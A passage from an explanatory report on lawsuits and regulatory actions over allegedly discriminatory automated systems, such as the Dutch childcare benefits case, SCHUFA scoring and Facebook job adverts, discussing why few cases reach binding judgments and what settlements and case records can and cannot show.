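| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, lawyers, journalists and politicians | Over 2 years from the start of the regulator's inquiry to the fine | Yes, under data protection law | Nationality removed before the ruling |
| SCHUFA | Refused borrower | 3½ years from the regulator's rejection of her complaint | None alleged | Limits on lenders' reliance on scores |
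| Facebook job adverts | Campaign group | 20 months (Netherlands), 28 months (France) | Yes, not binding | None ordered |

None of these cases has produced a binding court judgment that a machine learning system unlawfully discriminated. The Bologna ruling comes closest, but it concerned a fairly simple ranking based on attendance.

The people who complained had usually noticed something odd about their own treatment, such as a rejection in the middle of the night or a score that ignored a guaranteed income. Customers first complained about the Apple Card partly because some married couples compared their credit limits, which strangers rarely do. A small penalty spread across thousands of applicants leaves no such clue. Global Witness could detect a pattern because it bought the adverts itself, but nobody can buy similar access to an employer's résumé screener.

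Regulators were better at obtaining evidence than private plaintiffs. The Dutch data protection authority could inspect how the tax authority used nationality, and New York's regulator could analyse the records of applicants who had never complained, while Mobley has spent years arguing about which customers used which features. But a regulator has to choose to investigate, and the EEOC, which supported Mobley's case in 2024, has since stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

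The most detailed changes came from settlements, because the parties can agree on terms that a court might not order. A settlement also spares the claimants the risk of losing. But no judge decides whether the system was lawful, so the next claimant has to argue the same points again, and another company with a similar model does not have to change anything.

These cases are also a poor sample of biased systems. Lawyers choose cases with sympathetic clients and companies that can pay, and journalists report the most striking ones. A company may settle because its records look bad or because a trial would cost more. Complaints that end in a private payment seldom appear in any database, and neither do victims who never learned that software assessed them. The seven settlements among the 15 US actions therefore can't show how often biased systems get corrected, or even how often claimants succeed.

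The same records could also understate what litigation achieves. If a vendor reads about *Mobley* and quietly tests its product or removes a feature, court files won't show it. Measuring that effect would require comparing companies' models from before and after a well-known case, and the companies have little reason to share them.
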